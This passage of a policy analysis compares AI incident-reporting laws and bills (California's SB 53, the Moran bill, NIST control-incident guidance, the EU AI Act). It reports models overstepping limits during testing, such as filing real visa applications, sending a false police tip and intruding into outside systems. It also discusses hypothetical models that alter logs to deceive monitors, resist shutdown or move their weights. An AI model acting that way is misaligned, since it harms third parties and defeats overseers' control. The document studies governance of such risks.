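Neither bill mentioned tests. When a red team (people who attack a system on its developer's behalf) gets past a model's safety filter, that is arguably a critical failure of a technical control, and the result is evidence of risk. A regulator would probably have read "incident" to exclude planned work, but a cautious lawyer could have advised the company to report every successful red-team attack.

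### Deception under SB 53

SB 53 has one reporting trigger that requires no harm. It applies when a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Each of these conditions narrows the trigger. A model that openly ignores a shutdown order does not meet it, because it deceives no one, and neither does a model that misleads a customer but not its developer. The added risk must also meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which sets a high threshold for casualties and damage.

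The condition on risk will probably cause the most argument. Suppose a model that maintains a company's internal software takes a forbidden shortcut, then alters a log to hide it from the monitor. Because the shortcut did no damage, the company might reasonably say that the event demonstrates nothing about catastrophes. A regulator could reasonably reply that a model that hides small things from its monitor may also hide large ones.

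The exclusion for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit deception. It does not apply if a developer is measuring how well a model writes code and the model hides part of its work from the monitor. This limit matters because the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face began in a test of hacking ability.

In another respect, the exclusion is too broad. A developer may test its model for deception, find that it deceives people reliably and skilfully, and still have nothing to report under this trigger.

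The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill from July, copies SB 53's deception trigger almost word for word. It also removes the injury requirement from two of SB 53's other triggers, so theft of weights and loss of control count as critical safety incidents even when nobody gets hurt. This change fixes the main weakness of the Californian law on theft, but it creates a problem for loss of control, which neither text defines. California's injury requirement at least excludes trivial cases, such as a chatbot ignoring an instruction about its tone.

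### The Moran bill's seven categories

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Moran introduced in the U.S. House in June, covers far more than the other bills. It would apply to models that the Secretary of Commerce designates as significant risks to national security or public safety.

| Category | What the developer must report | Limit for tests |
|---|---|---|
| A. Evading control | A model attempting to evade oversight, deceive evaluators or operators, get round safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access | Excludes some behaviour in tests designed to elicit it |
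| B. Weights | Theft, unauthorised access, or attempted theft with a credible prospect of success; a model's own attempt to move its weights | The words "outside of a testing environment", for a model's own attempts |
| C. Cyber | Capabilities that could materially help attacks on important software or infrastructure | None |
| D. AI development | Evidence that a model can materially speed up or automate AI development "when unprompted" | None, but most tests involve a prompt |
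| E. Weapons | Capabilities that could materially help people get CBRN or explosive weapons | None |
| F. Near misses | Events of the above kinds that only luck prevented | None of its own |
| G. Other | Whatever the Secretary adds by regulation | Left to the Secretary |

Category A has no risk threshold. An agent that repairs software will sometimes try a command it has no permission to run, fail, and look for another way to do the job. A literal reading of the bill would require a report each time, because the model attempted to gain unauthorised access. SB 53 avoids this by requiring a report only if there is an increase in catastrophic risk.

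The bill's exclusion for tests resembles SB 53's but covers much less. To be excluded, the behaviour must come "solely" from an evaluation designed to elicit it, the model must not be in production, and the behaviour must be "not indicative of analogous behavior in deployment". But these evaluations are usually meant to show how a model would behave in deployment. Deception found in a realistic test would therefore be reportable while deception found in an artificial one would not, so a company could reduce the number of reports it has to file by making its tests less realistic.

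The phrase "outside of a testing environment" in category B is ambiguous. It may describe where the model makes its attempt, in which case nothing a model does with its weights during a test is reportable, or where the model tries to send its weights. The second reading is more sensible, because a model trying to move its weights from a test environment onto the open internet is serious.

Categories C and E cover capabilities, which developers usually discover through tests. In an uplift study, for example, people with no expertise attempt a task with and without the model's help. If novices did much better at planning a biological attack with the model, the developer would have to report within seven days. A government would want to know, but the study is planned safety work, and nothing has gone wrong.

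The wording also fits capabilities badly, because the bill requires a report after reportable activity "has occurred", and a capability is a lasting property of the model. It is unclear whether each new test of the same model, or each slightly better successor, would start another seven-day reporting period. The bill also requires supplementary reports as material information emerges, which suggests one report for each capability, with updates.

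Category D has the opposite problem, because the word "unprompted" could exclude almost everything. Researchers give instructions to the models they use to run experiments, so a model that did most of a company's research on instruction would arguably never trigger a report. Yet research done this way is the most likely way for AI to speed up its own development. The drafters may have meant a model that works without detailed guidance, but the bill does not define "unprompted".

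The near-miss category is better drafted because it separates luck from a working defence. It applies when a serious event was reasonably likely and was prevented only by something unrelated to the developer's safeguards, such as a user's incompetence. It therefore covers a case in which a filter fails and the user gives up, but not one in which the filter blocks a dangerous answer. The category was a new step, as Gomez and colleagues found that no binding AI framework required near-miss reports as of April 2026.

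Regulations could fix some of these faults. The bill directs the Secretary to describe the reportable information clearly and to minimise ambiguity and undue burden. But the categories would be set by statute, so a regulation could not delete one.

### Control incidents and attacks from outside

On 16 October 2026, three American agencies published the US government's most careful definition so far of a model exceeding its limits. It appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure. The document contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name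 for AI.

A "control incident" happens when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to define the agent's task or keep humans in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes a "control near-miss" as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. The guidance's examples include moving physical equipment in unauthorised ways, contacting outsiders and making payments without permission.

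An event can count as an incident even if it harms nobody. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, gives an example that Anthropic disclosed in October. During testing, a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. This would be hard to report under SB 53, because the model did not obviously deceive its developer and nobody was injured. But it looks like a control incident under the federal definition, if filing false applications is "significant".

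The guidance counts an agent's misbehaviour as instructed if an outsider's attack caused it, and does not treat the attack as the primary cause of a control incident. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page that the agent reads (prompt injection) or build a secret behaviour into the model during training (a backdoor). In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. The two can overlap, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without being told to.

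The distinction is useful because the two problems need different responses. If someone planted instructions, investigators need to find them and block the route they used. If the model acted without planted instructions, other copies may do the same, so the developer has to pause similar agents and look for the cause in the model's training. The guidance also advises companies to recover from an incident during training without reinforcing the behaviour or making it harder to detect.

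NIST also plans to treat these subjects separately in its wider guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a planned part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and a possible second part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga calls the exclusion of attacks a blind spot. He writes from the position of companies that an agent might damage, for which it makes little difference who gave the instructions. His company sells security services, so he has an interest in broader guidance, but his criticism would be strong if a legislature turned this definition into a reporting duty. A developer may need days or weeks to work out whether an agent followed hidden instructions, so a law should require a report of the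 unauthorised action first and let investigators classify it later.

The definition would also be too narrow to be a law's only risk trigger. If a person gets a model to help with a nerve agent, that is not a control incident, because the person instructed the model. The theft of weights by human hackers is not one either. But the definition could give "loss of control" a meaning, which SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do not. It may gain some legal force without legislation, since the National Law Review predicts that it will influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits.

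### Dangers that never become an event

Even a well-worded trigger can fail if nobody recognises that it has been met. Gomez and colleagues identify four patterns in current laws that leave incidents undetected. Laws require confirmed harm even when the danger is visible earlier, assess each incident separately, use legal tests that developers cannot apply to their data, and assume that every incident is a distinct event.

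Assessing incidents one at a time hides their cumulative harm. At the peak of one episode, people used xAI's Grok to make about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. On the severity scale that Gomez and colleagues used, each image scored as a moderate harm, but the millions of images together scored as severe. To address this problem, EU rules require financial firms to combine computer incidents that share a root cause.

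Harms that continue over time, instead of occurring on a particular day, are harder to cover with rules that treat every incident as a distinct event. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues call this a standing condition and propose that developers monitor the rate and report an abnormal rise, as banks do with fraud losses. This would require agreed categories of harm and a reliable baseline, and neither exists yet.

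The idea comes from work on psychological harm and manipulation, but it also explains why the Moran bill handles capabilities badly. A model's skill at cyberattacks is also a standing condition. A more workable trigger would be a change, such as the first time a model passes a threshold that the developer or regulator set in advance.

Under the framework by Gomez and colleagues, CBRN assistance, theft of model weights and loss of developer control lead to immediate escalation, without an assessment of harm. However, assessors must first decide whether AI was a cause. When Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on an alleged ricin plot in India, they discarded the case because nobody had confirmed that the suspects used AI. This may be right for an international response, the framework's purpose. A national reporting duty should not copy that order, because a developer that finds a suspect's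 chat logs may have the only evidence that AI was involved.

### An incident as a broken safety claim

Ortega's proposed national security regime would have three phases and no fixed list of events.

- Preparation. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security. Each claim rests on evidence, such as the results of an uplift study. Any event that weakens a claim is an incident.
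- Rapid response. The developer notifies a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. If necessary, the agency coordinates the work of containing it.
- Hardening defences. The agency investigates the cause, with access to the model and its documentation. It can then order every relevant developer to improve its safety and security procedures.

For example, suppose a developer claims that its model cannot meaningfully help a technically skilled person without cyber expertise carry out a certain attack on critical infrastructure. After release, the developer finds that the model is guiding someone through that attack on an electricity substation. The claim was false, so the developer must report the incident, whether or not the attack succeeds.

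This supplies the baseline the RAISE Act lacked. "Increased risk" then means more risk than the developer told the government to expect. Ortega argues this test is also easier to apply than the OECD's definition of a serious hazard, an event that "could plausibly lead" to grave harm. For instance, the staff on duty may not know enough about water plants to judge whether an attack on one could plausibly lead to a disaster.

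A developer could reduce its duty by claiming less. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as "no unacceptable cyber risk". But broad claims bring back much of the vagueness, because deciding whether an attack weakens that claim is not much easier than deciding whether it could plausibly lead to serious harm. The regime would work best with narrow claims, which developers would have a reason to avoid. Ortega also leaves open how strong the evidence must be before an event "weakens" a claim.

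The proposal covers only models that the public can use. This works well for tests before release, because their results go into the national security case and are not incidents. But the regime would miss an agent that escapes its limits during training or evaluation, although Ortega notes that developers could write similar cases for internal use.

### Test results and accidents

When a developer finds a capability in a planned test, the finding is a test result rather than an accident. If an agent breaks out of that test, the breakout is an accident, even if the developer learns something from it. The table applies four of the definitions to cases of both kinds, and to a theft for comparison.

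| What happens | RAISE Act as first passed | SB 53 | Moran bill | Federal control incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers tell a model to attack a simulated power grid, and it succeeds | Probably not | No | Yes, if the capability poses a serious risk | No, the agent followed instructions |
| A test designed to elicit deception finds it | Possibly | No | Only if the model would probably do the same in deployment | Unclear, as the model may defeat only a decoy control |
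| A model hides its actions from the monitor during a coding test | Yes, if this is evidence of a higher risk of critical harm | Yes, if it demonstrates materially higher catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, if the actions are significant |
| Hackers steal the weights and nobody gets hurt | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is demonstrably higher | No | Yes | No, this is a cybersecurity incident |

SB 53 and the federal guidance draw the clearest line between test results and accidents. SB 53 uses the purpose of the test, and the guidance uses the operator's instructions to the agent. The guidance's method is probably more robust because it works the same way in training, testing and ordinary use. It also relies on instructions that are on record, whereas a developer could describe almost any evaluation afterwards as one designed to elicit bad behaviour.

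The Moran bill would make much routine safety testing reportable. One argument for this is that the government has a strong interest in learning that a model can help novices build weapons, and it matters little to the public whether the developer found out through a test or a disaster. Gomez and colleagues would nonetheless limit immediate escalation to dangers that appear when people are using a model, excluding those found by red teams and internal evaluations.

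The better reason to leave test results out of an incident duty is that including them could discourage testing. If a bad result brings a seven-day deadline and possible fines, a company can reduce what it has to report by testing less. The Moran bill reduces this problem by restricting how governments and courts can use the reports, but it does not require any testing, so a developer that never runs an uplift study may never "know" or "reasonably believe" that its model has the capability.

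A duty to test, with results due on a schedule, avoids this. SB 53 already has part of such a system, separate from its incident reports. Large frontier developers must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to the state every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. A legislature could add a requirement to report immediately any result that crosses a threshold set in advance, such as a finding that a model can help a novice make a pathogen, so that officials would not have to wait for the next scheduled summary.

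## Who must report, how fast and to whom

A legislature can narrow a reporting duty by limiting which companies it binds, even if the list of reportable events stays the same. If a law covers every death that an AI system causes but binds only the companies that train the very largest models, nobody has to report a death caused by a smaller model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

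### Thresholds of computing power and revenue

SB 53 uses two thresholds. The first, based on computing power, determines who has to report incidents. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations such as multiplications). Ten thousand chips that each performed 10^15 operations a second would need almost four months to reach that total. Later fine-tuning counts toward it. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold.

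Under the second threshold, a frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Legislators raised the threshold to that amount before passing the bill.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue. Only large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework and send the state confidential summaries of risk from internal use. News accounts often describe SB 53 as a law for companies above $500 million. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes it this way when explaining the rules on publishing risk assessments, which do apply only to those companies.

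SB 53's penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up that has done a huge training run but has few customers must report a critical safety incident, but the law sets no fine if it doesn't. An independent company whose revenue jumps from $100 million to $2 billion in a year also counts as small until the following January. There are probably few such companies, because training runs of this size are expensive.

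A computing threshold lets a company tell before it starts training whether the law will apply. But it measures only the computing power that went into a model, and a model trained with less can still be dangerous. At a California legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, asked whether the threshold should be lowered, since less capable models were now doing dangerous things too. She said that one of the models in Anthropic's own recent security incidents was not a frontier model. She also described attackers who split an attack into simple steps, give some to weaker models, and return to a frontier model to finish.

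Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

California's threshold may also miss modified versions of models whose weights anyone can download. If a company slightly retrains a published frontier model to remove its safeguards, the modified model arguably counts as a frontier model, because the total computing power includes the original training run. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used", and this company used very little. It probably has no duty to report, and the original developer may not know that the modified version exists.

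According to the text in AGORA, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review these numbers each year, starting by January 2027, and recommend whether to update the definitions. The department must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify that it does. It can only recommend changes, so any change needs a new law. Until then, SB 53 encourages but does not require reports about models below the threshold.

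Changing the thresholds would also affect competition. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, then argued in August 2026 that the law should go further. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suggested that a stricter law might help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. Exempting small companies from the most expensive duties reasonably answers that concern. The concern is a weaker reason to exempt them from penalties for hiding an incident, because a company with no incidents has nothing to file.

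### Did SB 53 cover anyone when it passed?

It is hard to establish which companies SB 53 binds. A news report in September 2025 named five. But at the August 2026 hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was no secret that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed.

When Bauer-Kahan spoke of unmet thresholds, she almost certainly meant those that determine which companies qualify, although Mission Local took her to mean those for how serious an incident must be. In the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), she called the unmet thresholds the "primary problem" and then raised the requirement of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage as a "secondary problem". She later listed the requirements one by one, starting with the "flat threshold". This is probably a transcription error,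 since the transcript is machine-made and "FLOP threshold" is the usual name for a limit on computing power.

Bauer-Kahan was almost certainly referring to computing power rather than revenue, because Google and Meta each earn many times $500 million. She gave no evidence, and her claim is difficult to check because companies seldom publish how much computing power they use. Even if nobody had finished a model above 10^26 operations by September 2025, the law would still have covered any company that had begun training one. The news report and Bauer-Kahan could therefore both be partly right, if the report listed companies expected to qualify and she was counting finished models.

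The dispute matters less for incidents in 2026. The law took effect on 1 January that year (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026), and companies have trained larger models since it passed. State officials also treat the leading developers as covered. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told the hearing that after the summer's incidents the state had briefed frontier developers on their duties under SB 53.

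Bauer-Kahan's other complaint, that nobody could tell whether companies were complying, is harder to dismiss. SB 53 doesn't require companies to register, so each one decides for itself whether it meets the thresholds. If a company files no reports, the state cannot easily tell whether the company had no incidents, failed to report one, or decided that the law didn't apply to it.

### Models chosen by an agency

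The Moran bill lets the Secretary of Commerce choose which models to cover instead of setting fixed numerical thresholds. Because an agency can react to what a model does, a cheaply trained model that turned out to be excellent at hacking could be covered within weeks.

The weakness of designation is that the government has to know about a model before it can designate it. One of the models in the Hugging Face breach was a research prototype that OpenAI used only internally. The prototype would not have been designated, and no duty to report would have applied to it, unless OpenAI had already told the Department of Commerce about it or the department had designated models by broad class. Designation also lets a political appointee decide which companies are bound, and a company that expects to be designated has a strong reason to lobby against it.

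The EU's combination of a numerical threshold and designation seems better than either alone. The threshold covers the largest models without an official having to act, and designation can add dangerous models that fall below it.

### Developers, deployers and testers

Most American proposals would require only developers to report. Developers are few and have the technical staff to investigate, whereas a law that also covered every business using a chatbot would apply to a very large number of businesses with little to report. However, a developer may never learn of an incident.

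The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, usually can't learn of an incident involving it. At the August hearing, a witness from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which researches the security of power grids and other infrastructure, explained that the developer of such a model cannot see how people use it or revoke their access. He added that utilities have good reasons to choose these models because regulations forbid some of their control data from leaving their own systems. He said the only capable models that are currently practical to run on a network with no outside connection are Chinese.

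This is a problem for a duty meant to cover disruption of critical infrastructure. If a Chinese open-weight model contributed to a blackout at an American utility, the model's developer could not observe the event and would have little reason to report to California. Only the utility could report the model's role. Legislators could extend the duty to a limited group of deployers, such as operators of power systems, water systems and hospitals, without covering every business that uses a chatbot.

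Outside testers can also know things that the developer doesn't. Guru told the hearing that a partner organisation ran the tests in which Anthropic's models got into the systems of three real organisations. The model was told in the test instructions that it had no internet access, but the partner had left a connection open. SB 53 makes the developer responsible for reporting incidents involving its models, but doesn't require a testing company to tell the developer or the state what it sees. A developer can add this duty to its contract with the tester, and a law could require developers to do so.

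### Models in training, testing and internal use

A reporting duty limited to released models would not have covered the best-known incidents of summer 2026. Snow described them as cases in which companies were training or testing their systems internally, no human attacker was involved, and the harm reached businesses that did not know about it.

SB 53 requires developers to report any critical safety incident "pertaining to" their frontier models, whether or not those models have been released. The state's report form must include a question on whether the incident was associated with internal use. The law limits the reporting duty through its definition of a critical safety incident.

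Models still in training are less clearly covered. The law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A company halfway through such a run is already a frontier developer, but its unfinished model may not yet be a frontier model. If that model caused an injury, the company could argue that the incident did not pertain to a frontier model. A court might reject that literal reading, because the definition of a frontier developer is plainly based on the finished run, but legislators could easily remove the doubt by including models in training.

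Large developers' quarterly summaries of their risk assessments partly overlap with incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict the summaries to staff who need to know, and Snow expects them to help the state spot patterns of risk. But they are a poor substitute for incident reports, because they describe what the company thinks could go wrong and may arrive months after an incident.

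The EU's rules depend more on whether a system has been released. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems "placed on the Union market", and the duties on general-purpose models also apply mainly to models on the market. A prototype that never left the laboratory would probably fall outside both.

### Deadlines, recipients and penalties compared

The EU has two rows in the table, one for each of its duties. Its code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the Act.

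| Law or bill | Who is bound | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | All frontier developers | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour rule, an appropriate authority such as the police | Exempt from public records requests; the state may share reports with other agencies | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
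| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, probably from December 2027 | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure disruption | National authority where the incident occurred | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Set by each member state |
| EU AI Act and code, general-purpose models | Developers of models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code, depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | As above | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
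| Moran bill | Developers of designated models | 7 days from discovery | Department of Commerce | Limits on how governments and courts may use reports | Possible fines |

New York and Illinois have since passed laws that Snow described as very similar to SB 53. New York's sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours.

The penalties differ more than the deadlines. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion as much as €600 million. A possible $1 million fine is a weak reason to file a frank report that might lead to a lawsuit over a death. Bad publicity and the risk that an employee speaks out probably matter more to a large company than the fine does.

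California's 24-hour reporting rule is narrow. It applies when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but most types of event qualify as critical safety incidents only after someone has been hurt. If thieves steal a model's weights and are about to use them in an attack, the 24-hour deadline doesn't apply because the theft isn't yet a critical safety incident. The rule is useful mainly when someone has been injured and more injuries are likely, or when a model has deceived its developer in a way that meets the law's test for catastrophic risk.

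### When the deadline starts to run

A 15-day deadline means little unless the law specifies when it starts. It could start on the day of the event, the day the company discovers it, or the day the company concludes that it must be reported.

SB 53 gives companies 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, which is easy to confuse with 15 days from the incident itself. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill counts from the incident in its opening summary, but later counts from discovery, as the law does.

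An incident that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 shows why this choice matters. In July, a model the company was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia Police Department. Anthropic detected the incident in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer. The police criticised what they described as a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting it.

SB 53 would have required a report of the tip only if it had led to an injury, because the model deceived the police and not its developer. But suppose a law did cover the tip and set California's 15-day deadline for reporting it.

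- Counting from the event, the deadline would have passed by mid-August at the latest, more than a month before Anthropic knew that anything had happened.
- Counting from discovery, Anthropic would have had until some time in the first half of October. It could have filed on time, and complied fully, almost three months after the model sent the tip.
- Counting from a finding that the event qualified, the period would have begun only when Anthropic's staff or lawyers reached that conclusion. If they decided that a false tip was too minor, it would never have begun.

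Few laws use the first rule because it punishes companies for failing to report incidents they didn't know about. The third gives the company control over its own deadline. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. To limit stalling, the SEC also requires companies to make that determination without unreasonable delay.

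SB 53's deadline runs from discovery, but for some events its rule comes close to the third kind. The 15 days start when a developer discovers "the critical safety incident", and theft of weights becomes one only when it results in death or injury. If a company detects a theft in March and learns in June that someone used the model to hurt people, the 15 days presumably start in June. For deception, a company could say that it discovered an altered log in March but did not understand until June that the log demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

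Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, a provider must report a serious incident immediately after finding a likely causal link between its AI system and the incident, and in any case within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The 15-day limit applies even if the provider is still investigating the cause. The provider may send an incomplete first report and add the rest later.

California may soon shorten its own deadline. A panel of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom has recommended cutting it from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This looks feasible because, under the codified section in Counsel Stack, the report form has to cover only four things: the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. Only the reasons are likely to need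 much analysis, and the developer can amend the report afterwards.

But a 48-hour deadline would have made little difference in Philadelphia, where most of the delay came before discovery. When deadlines run from discovery, a company that monitors its models closely must report more incidents, and sooner, than one that doesn't. Anthropic found the three intrusions from its partner's tests only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search about 141,000 old test logs, and without that search no deadline would have started.

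A legislature could reduce this problem by counting the reporting deadline from the day the company knew of the incident or should have known with reasonable care. American health-privacy rules already treat data breaches this way. The standard would cause arguments about what counts as reasonable monitoring, particularly when a company runs millions of tests, but it would at least give a regulator grounds to ask why a model's message to a police department went unnoticed for two months.

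### Who needs to know

The best recipient depends on what the report is for. California sends reports to its emergency office, while only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. This separation may encourage candour only a little, because the emergency office can pass reports to other state agencies, the Legislature and the federal government. The public will see only an annual summary, starting in 2027, with the companies' names removed.

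SB 53 also allows federal reporting to replace reporting to the state. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's, or at least as strict. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal standard, and does so, meets the state's reporting rules even if it sends no report to California. This would spare companies from writing the same report twice. But unless California arranged to receive copies, it could learn about an incident at a company in San Francisco only from federal officials, or not at all.

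These recipients may not be the people who most need the information. In July, the Philadelphia police needed to know that a tip was false before they spent time on it or questioned someone. A confidential report to an office in California would not have told them. Merken and Scarcella point out that all 50 states already require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. SB 53 has no similar duty to warn a business, agency or individual affected by an AI incident, but adding one would be simple. When the developer sent its report to the government, it would also tell the affected party, unless the police asked it to wait.

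## How California narrowed its reporting duty to get a law

California is the closest thing to a test of whether a narrower reporting duty is easier to pass. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a broad duty to report AI safety incidents. A year later he signed SB 53, whose reporting duty legislators had narrowed in the final weeks. The record only partly supports the conclusion that this narrowing produced the law, because SB 53 also left out most of what companies had disliked in SB 1047.

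### SB 1047 and the veto

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both bills. The reporting duty was a small part of SB 1047 and changed little during the negotiations. In April 2024, the bill would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new state office, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). By August, the reports were to go to the Attorney General instead, but the deadline was the same, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. The trigger was broad and could cover the theft of a model's weights even if nobody got hurt.

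Most of the bill was about preventing harm. Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), developers of the largest models would have had to:

- build in the ability to shut down every copy they controlled before they started training
- write a safety protocol and make sure that staff followed it
- refrain from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm
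- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026

The bill also created a Board of Frontier Models and made operators of large computing clusters check what their customers were doing. A developer whose violation led to harm or an imminent danger to the public could be fined up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for a repeat offence. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million.

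The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August 2024 and the Senate passed it the next day. By then 165 companies and organisations had registered opposition, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Eight of California's members of Congress also wrote to Newsom, calling the concerns behind the bill hypothetical, Mission Local reported. Newsom vetoed the bill in late September.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also said that it did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that regulation should follow evidence about how AI systems were developing. He did not mention incident reporting in the long extract that the legislature later reprinted.

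Newsom then convened a group of experts, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley. Their final report, published on 17 June 2025, recommended mandatory reporting by developers and voluntary reporting by users. SB 53 did not yet contain any mandatory reporting. The report also noted that monitoring in other industries covers near misses as well as accidents.

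### What the 37–0 vote was about

The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May 2025. The bill almost certainly did not contain a reporting duty yet, so the vote is weak evidence that senators would unanimously accept one.

In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) described a version of the bill that protected employees who warned of serious dangers at AI companies and started planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. Nobody had sent the committee an objection in time for its hearing. On the day before the floor vote, the California Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025) still listed the bill under "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers".

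That heading is weak evidence by itself, because the bill still had it in July, after gaining a reporting duty. The opponents' objections are better evidence. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies listed the incident reporting rules among the problems created by Wiener's amendments of 8 July. The 37–0 vote therefore shows that whistleblower protection and a computing cluster were uncontroversial, but it is not useful evidence about incident reporting.

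### The duty at its widest

The amendments of 8 July gave developers 15 days to report four kinds of incident to the Attorney General. At the hearing eight days later, Wiener agreed to further amendments, most of which strengthened the duty.

- A developer would have to report the first time a model reached one of the danger thresholds in the developer's own safety protocol.
- The bill gained its 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent danger of death or serious injury.
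- The number of casualties that made a risk "catastrophic" fell from more than 100 to more than 50. Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, had asked Wiener why he chose 100. The San Francisco Public Press dates this change to September, but it is already in the July amendments.

One amendment limited the duty to companies with annual revenue above $100 million. The committee approved the bill by 10 votes to 0. This vote is more relevant than the Senate's because the members knew they were approving a duty to report every theft of a model's weights. But neither house held a floor vote on that version.

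### Thirteen concessions

The bill then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which decides in private which bills with significant costs may go to the floor. The committee released SB 53 on 29 August with amendments, which were added to the text on 2 September. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of that text for the Assembly floor, gives the revenue threshold as $500 million and no longer mentions audits. Reports would still go to the Attorney General. A second, larger set of amendments followed on 5 September.

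The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reviewed the amended bill on 11 September. Its analysis for the hearing, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists 13 ways the bill had been narrowed since July "to address opposition concerns". Several did not concern incident reports. Legislators dropped the audits due to start in 2030, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, barred cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models, and made companies' assessments of risk from internal use confidential. They also removed the Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the law covers.

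The concession with the most direct effect on reporting narrowed "certain categories of critical safety incidents to those that actually result in harm". The table compares the triggers agreed in July with those in the text of 5 September.

| Event | July 2025 | 5 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of weights | Always reportable | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
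| Loss of control | If it causes death, injury or property loss | Only if it causes death or injury |
| Model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring | Reportable outside tests designed to elicit it | Must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Model first reaches a danger threshold | Reportable | Deleted |
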